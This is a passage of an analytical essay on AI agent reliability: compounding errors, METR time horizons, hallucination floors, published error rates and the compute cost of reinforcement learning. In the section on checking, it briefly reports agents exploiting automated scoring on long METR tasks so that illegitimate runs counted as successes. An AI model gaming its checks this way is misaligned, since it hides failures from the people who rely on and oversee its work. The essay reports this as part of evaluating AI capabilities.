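Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumptions with a task so simple that a model could fail only by making mistakes in carrying it out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing out any steps.

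All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result, but the model almost never failed on the first turn, so its error rate was rising during the run.

The rise in errors might have come from long inputs or from the model's own wrong totals leading to more wrong totals. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was fully correct. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, even if they were large. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a network trained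 to produce the most likely continuation tends to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

LeCun's formula may therefore overestimate the accuracy of models of this kind. But the effect disappeared in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also discards the working from earlier turns, which may help. Deleting the earlier history, which shortens the input, reduced the problem in ordinary models too.

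In a further experiment, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80 percent of the time. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six, despite having about 670 billion and a trillion parameters respectively. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean one error in about 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's one in about 2,000.

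Sinha and colleagues' task involves adding numbers, which a calculator can do, and they say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and often more than one good plan. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers more varied tasks, with 10,664 agent runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a threshold. In the other eight, success followed a threshold. Strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failed abruptly, so tests on shorter tasks alone would have given developers no warning.

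### Ord's half-life model

Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so Toby Ord measures length in human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays over time, and each agent has a half-life T, the length of task that it completes half the time. For a task of length t,

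success = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of completing it. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The fraction of the half-life (the task length it completes 50 percent of the time) that it can complete 80 percent of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32. For 90 percent the fraction is about a seventh, and for 99 percent about a seventieth.

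Ord took his data from METR, which introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines length as the average time taken by those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person. The professionals were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably take less time.

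The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures from that month as about 55 minutes at 50 percent and 20 minutes at 80 percent, which also fit the half-life model.

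The fit is much worse for later models. The GPT-5 figures come from a forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both sets of figures predate the correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a report that METR published after the correction, in May 2026.

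| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | Ord |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | The Decoder |
| Best public models, February to March 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.9 hours | about 1.5 hours | Metavert |

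The newer models fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and less often on long ones. Ord has since changed his mind, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate declines as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that the curve cannot establish a decline in the failure rate either. Suppose an agent always solves half of all two-hour tasks and never solves the other half. Its success rate is 50 percent because it lacks some skill that half the tasks require, not because errors accumulate. When tasks differ in this way, easy tasks make up most of the successes at long lengths, so the failure rate seems to fall with length even if it is constant or rising within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

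Repeated runs help to distinguish these explanations, and they suggest that differences between tasks matter a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an even chance of success, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3 percent of tasks. Zhao also cites an analysis which found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be four times shorter under a pure half-life model, and equal to the ordinary horizon if agents always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

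Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's older data suggest that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Settling the question would require experiments on the same task at several lengths. The answer matters to the objection because an agent that fails for lack of a skill needs better training on that skill and would gain little from making fewer random slips.

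### Time horizons in late 2026

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about seven months.

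The trend in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

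The same proportional increase in task length is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily more difficult beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

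Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low standard and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. He is right about the data. METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the same trend at higher reliability because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates.

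A similar trend still leaves a large gap, and the size of the gap depends on the curve. With a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the half-life model gives a 99 percent horizon of 35 minutes. METR's S-curve has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where T is again the 50 percent horizon. The eightfold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons in spring 2026 implies β = 2/3. The 99 percent horizon is then T/99^1.5, or about two and a half minutes. An agent that can do a week's work half the time might thus be highly reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. If lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months, though, 99 percent success at any given length would follow 50 percent by about 22 months on the half-life model and by three years on the S-curve. That would be a delay of a few years, provided that the trend holds at levels of reliability where nobody has measured it.

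Success rates are lower on everyday work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon of 4 hours on METR's tasks with company data on real internal work, where he puts the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. In March, the figures were 23 and 13 percent.

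The half-life model would predict a steeper drop, since squaring 46 percent gives 21 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. This again looks more like a mixture of easy and hard tasks than a steady accumulation of errors.

### Checking and repairing

Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of its steps wrong, and a checker catches 90 percent of those errors so that the agent can redo the step. The effective error rate falls to about 0.1 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. If each check takes as much compute as the step itself, energy use roughly doubles. Achieving the same tenfold reduction by scaling up pre-training alone could take many times the compute, or be impossible.

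Checking along the way also makes the average number of steps needed grow in proportion to the length of the task, rather than exponentially. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If it finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it can check its work after every ten steps and redo only the faulty stage, each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the whole task takes about 1,100 steps. Software developers work in much this way when they run tests after each change.

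Agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had not worked, while a later model adapted to its mistakes. METR's time horizons include such recoveries, so they measure the combined effect of a model's errors and its corrections.

An agent can also start again from scratch. If someone can verify the answers, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

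1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on 50 percent of attempts has a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, which together use ten times the energy of one. If it stops at the first success, it needs only two attempts on average. Retrying helps weaker agents less. To reach a 99 percent chance of success, an agent that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts needs 44 attempts, and one that succeeds on 1 percent needs 459, when even a single long run uses a lot of energy.

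The formula fails when attempts are not independent. If GPT-5 has a 50 percent chance on each attempt at the third of tasks where it had mixed results, its average success rate near its horizon is 50 percent, as in the example. But ten attempts raise that rate only to 67 percent, because more attempts don't help with the third of tasks it never solves.

A checker that accepts some wrong answers also limits how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, about 9 percent of accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts it makes. If the agent is right only a tenth of the time, 47 percent of accepted answers are wrong, so the checker is least useful on the hardest problems. Proof checkers for formal mathematics are nearly perfect, which has helped AI systems solve open problems in that field. In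 other fields, even automatic scoring can fail. Metavert reports that on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring.

Asking a model to check itself is less dependable. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting a model to verify each answer did not fully eliminate self-conditioning, and that taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Asking models to reconsider can also lead them to replace correct answers with wrong ones, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*.

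Much professional work has no good checker. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because it too needs a way to tell good results from bad.

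Retrying or correcting mistakes later doesn't help when an action can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. An agent that makes one such mistake per thousand actions has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in its next thousand. METR's tasks seldom test this. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them penalize mistakes. These mistakes have to be caught before the agent acts, for example by having a person approve each payment, but then the agent can make payments no faster than that person can review them.

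## Checking whether errors have a floor and how often current models err

Several papers prove that some errors will remain however much a developer spends on training, and critics often cite them as evidence that LLMs can't do human-level work. Most of the proofs concern hallucination, which usually means a plausible but false statement, though some papers use the word for any wrong output. The height of this floor under the error rate matters because, if it were high enough, extra computing and electricity would be useless.

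### Questions designed to defeat the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat an LLM as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any string of text and always finishes with an answer. The ground truth is a second computable function, which gives the one correct answer to every string. By their definition, the model hallucinates if it still gets even one string wrong, no matter how many correct examples it has trained on.

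The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with an infinite table that has a row for every model, in every state of training, and a column for every possible string. The correct answer to the first string is defined to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second string to differ from the second model's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is then wrong about at least one string, and a variation of the proof makes each of them wrong about infinitely many. The proof doesn't depend on a model's internals, so it covers any architecture and any amount of training.

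But Xu and colleagues construct the ground truth to contradict the models, and it need not resemble anything that people ask. Their theorem also gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough good training data the probability of a hallucination can get as close to zero as one likes, even where the theorem of Xu and colleagues holds. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, infinitely many prompts are longer than a million words, but users hardly ever send one.

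A critic could reply that "enough" data may be more than anyone can collect, which is the original complaint about scaling. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language, so their proof gives no reason to think anyone could collect that much. But it does show that the diagonal argument can't settle the matter.

Xu and colleagues also describe two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and they call their main theorem "inapplicable" to a model that gets information about the ground truth from outside its training examples, such as a search engine or a database. They leave open how well such aids work at scale. If the brain's workings are computable, as many scientists assume, the theorem also applies to people.

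### Tasks too large for one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on how much computation a model does. To process a prompt of N tokens, a standard LLM performs roughly N² × d operations, where d is the number of values that represent each token. This count depends on the prompt's length, not its difficulty. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether a request to explain renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

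A theorem from 1965 establishes that for any limit on the number of steps, some problems need more. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will unavoidably hallucinate on tasks whose number of steps grows with the cube of their size or faster, and that a second model cannot reliably check the result. Their example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which takes about 10^17 comparisons by brute force. Dynamic programming, a standard shortcut, needs only about 400 million steps (20² × 2^20). A laptop can do that in seconds, and an LLM with access to a computer can write the program.

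The theorem compares rates of growth, so it doesn't give the problem size at which a model will fail. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, about a hundred-thousandth of the operations that the Llama model used on 17 tokens. If such a model gets the product wrong, the cause is not a shortage of operations.

A more serious gap in the argument is that the budget of N² × d covers a single pass through the network, while a reasoning model makes another pass for every token of its working. Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra passes help, but they call this an intuition that they will analyse later. One of their reasons is that a single step may itself require too much computing. This reason is weak, because people can break most long calculations into small steps, and a computer's processor also does a limited amount of work in each cycle.

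Their other reason is that models cannot write enough tokens, which is true for tasks whose solutions grow exponentially. They cite an Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, or about a million moves with 20 discs. But a proof can be very hard to find and still be short enough to write down. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the "complete accuracy collapse" that Apple reported with reasoning models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an OpenAI model's solution to a famous open problem in May 2026.

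Writing out the steps also helps with tiny tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, spelled out the letters and correctly counted one.

### Facts that the training data hardly mention

Of these arguments, only the one by Kalai and colleagues quantifies the floor. They start with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which is easier than writing. A model that cannot tell valid statements from plausible errors will also produce errors when it writes. Under their assumptions, its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging.

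They apply this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't infer from any pattern. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share estimates the probability that the next birthday someone asks about never appeared at all. A base model, meaning one that has gone through pre-training only, should therefore get at least about 20 percent wrong. The full bound is

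error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln M)/√M − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, w is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), M is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the statements to which it gives a 70 percent chance are true. With s = 0.20, a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 percent.

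It is reasonable to assume that base models are calibrated, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The idea comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of their earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it.

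The 18 percent floor applies to guesses about obscure facts and not to reasoning, though an error rate that high would be a serious problem for a lawyer or a doctor. Kalai and colleagues also write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a program that answers from a database and a calculator when it can and otherwise replies "I don't know". Later training can move an LLM in that direction by teaching it to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure.

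They think models still guess because developers reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

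which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake costs nine points. Changing the scoring in this way doesn't require a larger model.

### Information missing from the prompt

A prompt may also leave out something that the right answer depends on. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

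R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y before anyone has seen the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. Majumdar's theorem is that no model's output can contain more information about the desired output than the prompt does. More parameters or data can't change this, because processing a prompt cannot add information that was never in it.

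The ceiling, R*, is a share of uncertainty, not of correct answers. If yes and no are equally common answers to a set of questions, and each prompt points to the right one 90 percent of the time, then R* is 0.53. A model that follows the prompts is still right 90 percent of the time.

Majumdar divides the shortfall into missing information, which someone could supply, and matters of taste, which have no fixed answer. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code have no shortfall, so R* is 1. For factual questions and medical diagnosis, a search or another test can in principle eliminate the shortfall. It is permanent only for work such as fiction and open-ended advice, where a reader's disagreement is hardly an error in the way a wrong dose of medicine is. A person given only the same prompt would face the same ceiling, though an employee often knows things about the client that aren't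 in the prompt.

### From "never zero" to "never human-level"

People make mistakes too, so an error floor above zero rules out human-level work only if it is higher than the human error rate on the same task. None of the four arguments shows that it is. People don't know strangers' birthdays and can't compare 10^17 routes by hand. Kalai and colleagues point out that students also bluff in written exams.

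Critics answer that people notice their errors, ask for help and correct themselves. A Financial Express article about the Sikkas' paper describes a contract-reviewing AI agent that, when given a contract too complex for it, produces a plausible answer without stopping or expressing doubt. Tools may not solve this, because a model that cannot detect that it has reached its limit "may not know when to reach for the calculator".

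Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI, makes a related point about "unhumanlike failures" in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. One example is a system that does advanced mathematics but sometimes fails at elementary-school problems. A supervisor will find such errors harder to anticipate than a junior colleague's, even if the system makes fewer of them. In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus cites a review of reasoning failures by researchers at Caltech and Stanford. The review is a taxonomy, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often they make them.

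Some evidence supports the critics' answer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 answered confidently despite being unsure. But if Anthropic could detect that uncertainty, the model had some usable signal of it that its answers did not reflect. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a similar result for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. Better training might correct this without an increase in scale.

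Human checking is also fallible. Kalai and Vempala describe lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases, which the lawyers had believed were real.

Vishal Sikka, a co-author of the paper and former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, accepts that the limit applies only to a model on its own. He said of LLMs that "there is no way they can be reliable", but Futurism also quotes him as saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Companies already sell LLMs with search and code execution attached, so his theorem is a weak argument against the systems that people use.

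### Where the claim that reasoning models err more comes from

In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Both hallucinated more than the earlier reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, an internal test of facts about people. OpenAI also reported results on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The "neither" row below is 100% minus the right and wrong answers, assuming OpenAI counted both as shares of all questions.

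| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more correct claims and more incorrect ones. It attributed o4-mini's errors to the model's smaller size, which leaves it with less knowledge. Abstention explains only part of the difference between o1 and o3, because o3 was wrong in 36 percent of the answers it attempted, compared with 25 percent for o1.

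Whether o3 or o1 is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. With a penalty of one point per error, o3 scores 59 − 33 = 26 and o1 scores 47 − 16 = 31. They tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points per error.

Willison (2025) doubted that the change from 16 to 33 percent justified dozens of headlines about hallucination. He also noted that OpenAI did not seem to have shared any further details about PersonQA. All three models in the table are reasoning models, so the figures can't show that reasoning itself increases errors.

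### How one model can have many error rates

Suppose a model answers 100 questions without a search engine. It has a 98 percent chance of being right on each of 60 easy questions, 80 percent on each of 25 moderate ones and 20 percent on each of 15 obscure ones. Testing it on only the easy questions would give an error rate of 2 percent, while testing it on only the obscure ones would give 80 percent.

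Now suppose that search raises the model's chance of being right to 97 percent on the moderate questions and 70 percent on the obscure ones. Suppose also that the model judges this chance accurately and, when allowed to abstain, answers only if the chance is at least 90 percent.

| Conditions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, must answer | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Search, must answer | 94% | 6% | 0% |
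| No search, may abstain | 59% | 1% | 40% |
| Search, may abstain | 83% | 2% | 15% |

The system with the lowest error rate is also the least useful, leaving 40 percent of the questions unanswered. An error rate therefore means little unless we also know what share of the questions the model declined to answer.

### Error rates in 2026

Published error rates vary with the model, whether it can browse the web, and whether errors are counted by response or by claim. stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, relays OpenAI's average hallucination rates of 16.8 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was lower still with web browsing. Aigazine reports that 5.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses had at least one major error, probably with browsing on, but only 0.8 percent of its individual claims were wrong. The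 rate per response is much higher because a long answer contains many claims.

The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Some of the improvement may come from abstaining more often. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests, as the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026).

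Anthropic's results show the effect of abstention more clearly. In September 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, without access to sources, declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reproduces Anthropic's figure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which answered 70.2 percent of questions correctly on a revised version of SimpleQA. On a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, built from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language, that model gave wrong answers 12.1 percent of the time and tended to reply "Unsure" instead of guessing.

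Independent tests of everyday questions have found higher error rates for some products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, that tested seven chatbots and AI search products on voters' questions before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9 percent of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

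The error rate depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked about a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar.

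AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a much higher figure from the start-up Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of election answers from eight models. The 13.9 percent covers only voting logistics. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) reports that in January 2024 about 50 experts judged half of the answers from five models inaccurate. The three tests used different questions and methods, so they don't measure a trend.

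NPR doesn't report how often people get the same questions wrong, and OpenAI's 2025 card compares its models only with one another. For a fair human baseline, researchers would need to give election clerks or ordinary voters the same questions, time and access to search as the models. Without one, nobody can tell whether a voter who asks a chatbot is worse off than one who asks a neighbour or calls the county office.

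An error rate of one in three is too high for a service that voters rely on, whatever the human rate turns out to be. But election offices publish their deadlines, so a chatbot can avoid these errors by searching for the right page and copying the date correctly. This takes some extra tokens per question, and the developer doesn't have to repeat pre-training at a thousand times the scale.

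## Estimating the compute that better reasoning needs

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only pre-training, but developers can also improve a reasoning model by giving it more reinforcement learning or letting it write more tokens before it answers (inference scaling). A critic who has shown that larger pre-training runs are unaffordable still has to show the same for these two methods.

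Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because the model has to write out whole solutions and learns little from each. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 mathematics problems at every training step. A solution could be about 14,000 tokens long, but the model received only one score for all of it. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

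### How much comes from longer answers

The two methods are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make use of longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate them by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was built from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, drew a line through them, and measured how far below the line the earlier model's score fell. That gap is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length, and the rest of the gain came with answers up to 30 times as long.

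| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The last column doesn't mean that reinforcement learning contributed only 8 percent of the improvement on the mock AIME, because without it the earlier model could probably not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord is interested in who pays, since a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but an answer 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much on every question.

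### From one chart to a factor of 10,000

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong US high-school students. One plots the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against the compute used per answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compares the slopes:

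- More inference: from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase
- More reinforcement learning: from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase

Gaining the same 60 points through reinforcement learning takes 60/16.5, or 3.6, tenfold increases in compute, which is about 4,300 times as much. Ord treats the slope as half that of inference, which gives four tenfold increases and his figure of 10,000.

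A second OpenAI chart fits this estimate. It shows o1's and then o3's scores on another version of AIME during training, rising from about 26 to 88 percent over four tenfold increases in training compute, or 15.5 points for each. Ord also finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. o3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord infers this increase from the pattern, so it is not independent support.

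### A gain the size of one GPT generation

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. To convert such a step into reinforcement learning, Ord borrows an exchange rate from two earlier studies, one of them on board games. Both estimated that 100 times more training compute is worth about as much as 1,000 times more inference. That is three tenfold increases in inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many, so the answer is six:

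100 × pre-training ≈ 10^3 × inference ≈ 10^6 × reinforcement learning

An error in either exchange rate changes the exponent, so even a small error changes the estimate a lot. With the unrounded slopes, reinforcement learning needs 1.8 times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, and the estimate falls from a million times the compute to about 285,000 times. A commenter named Jacob on the forum version of the essay *How well does RL scale?* guesses that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pre-training, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. If Jacob is right, the same gain would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute.

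Jacob's reason is that developers can change some of the causes of the shallow slope. One cause is that answers get longer during training. Ord notes in reply that DeepSeek-R1's answers grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. This alone would halve the slope, and a developer could avoid some of the effect by limiting the length of answers.

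### Why the early gains were cheap

Reinforcement learning initially used a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply the amount it used many times with little effect on the total. In the table, pre-training compute is set at 1 and reinforcement learning compute rises tenfold with each row.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
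| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that each row gives about the same improvement as tripling the length of answers. The second row requires 9 percent more training compute, and the last requires more than nine times as much. He thinks that the compute used for reinforcement learning had grown about a million-fold by November 2025 while at most doubling total training compute, and that xAI's Grok 4 had already reached the row where reinforcement learning and pre-training use equal amounts. A second million-fold increase would raise the total by far more.

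### Five years of the world's electricity

Ord illustrates the second million-fold increase with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs in one data centre. Developers would have to replace every one of those GPUs with five new data centres of the same size, and then use five years of the world's electricity to train the model. He doesn't state the energy of the original run, but it follows from the other inputs:

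- Data centres: 200,000 × 5 = 1 million
- World electricity: about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year in round numbers, or 150,000 in five years
- Energy of the original run: 150,000 terawatt-hours ÷ 1 million = 150 gigawatt-hours

That is a plausible size for the run. If each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the data centre draws 280 megawatts and uses 150 gigawatt-hours in about 22 days. A run of three months at full power would raise the estimate from five years to about 20. But reinforcement learning was about half of Grok 4's training compute, so multiplying that half by a million multiplies the total by about 500,000, which halves the estimate.

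Power would be an even bigger obstacle than energy. A million such data centres would draw 280 terawatts, while the world's power stations produce about 3.4 terawatts on average.
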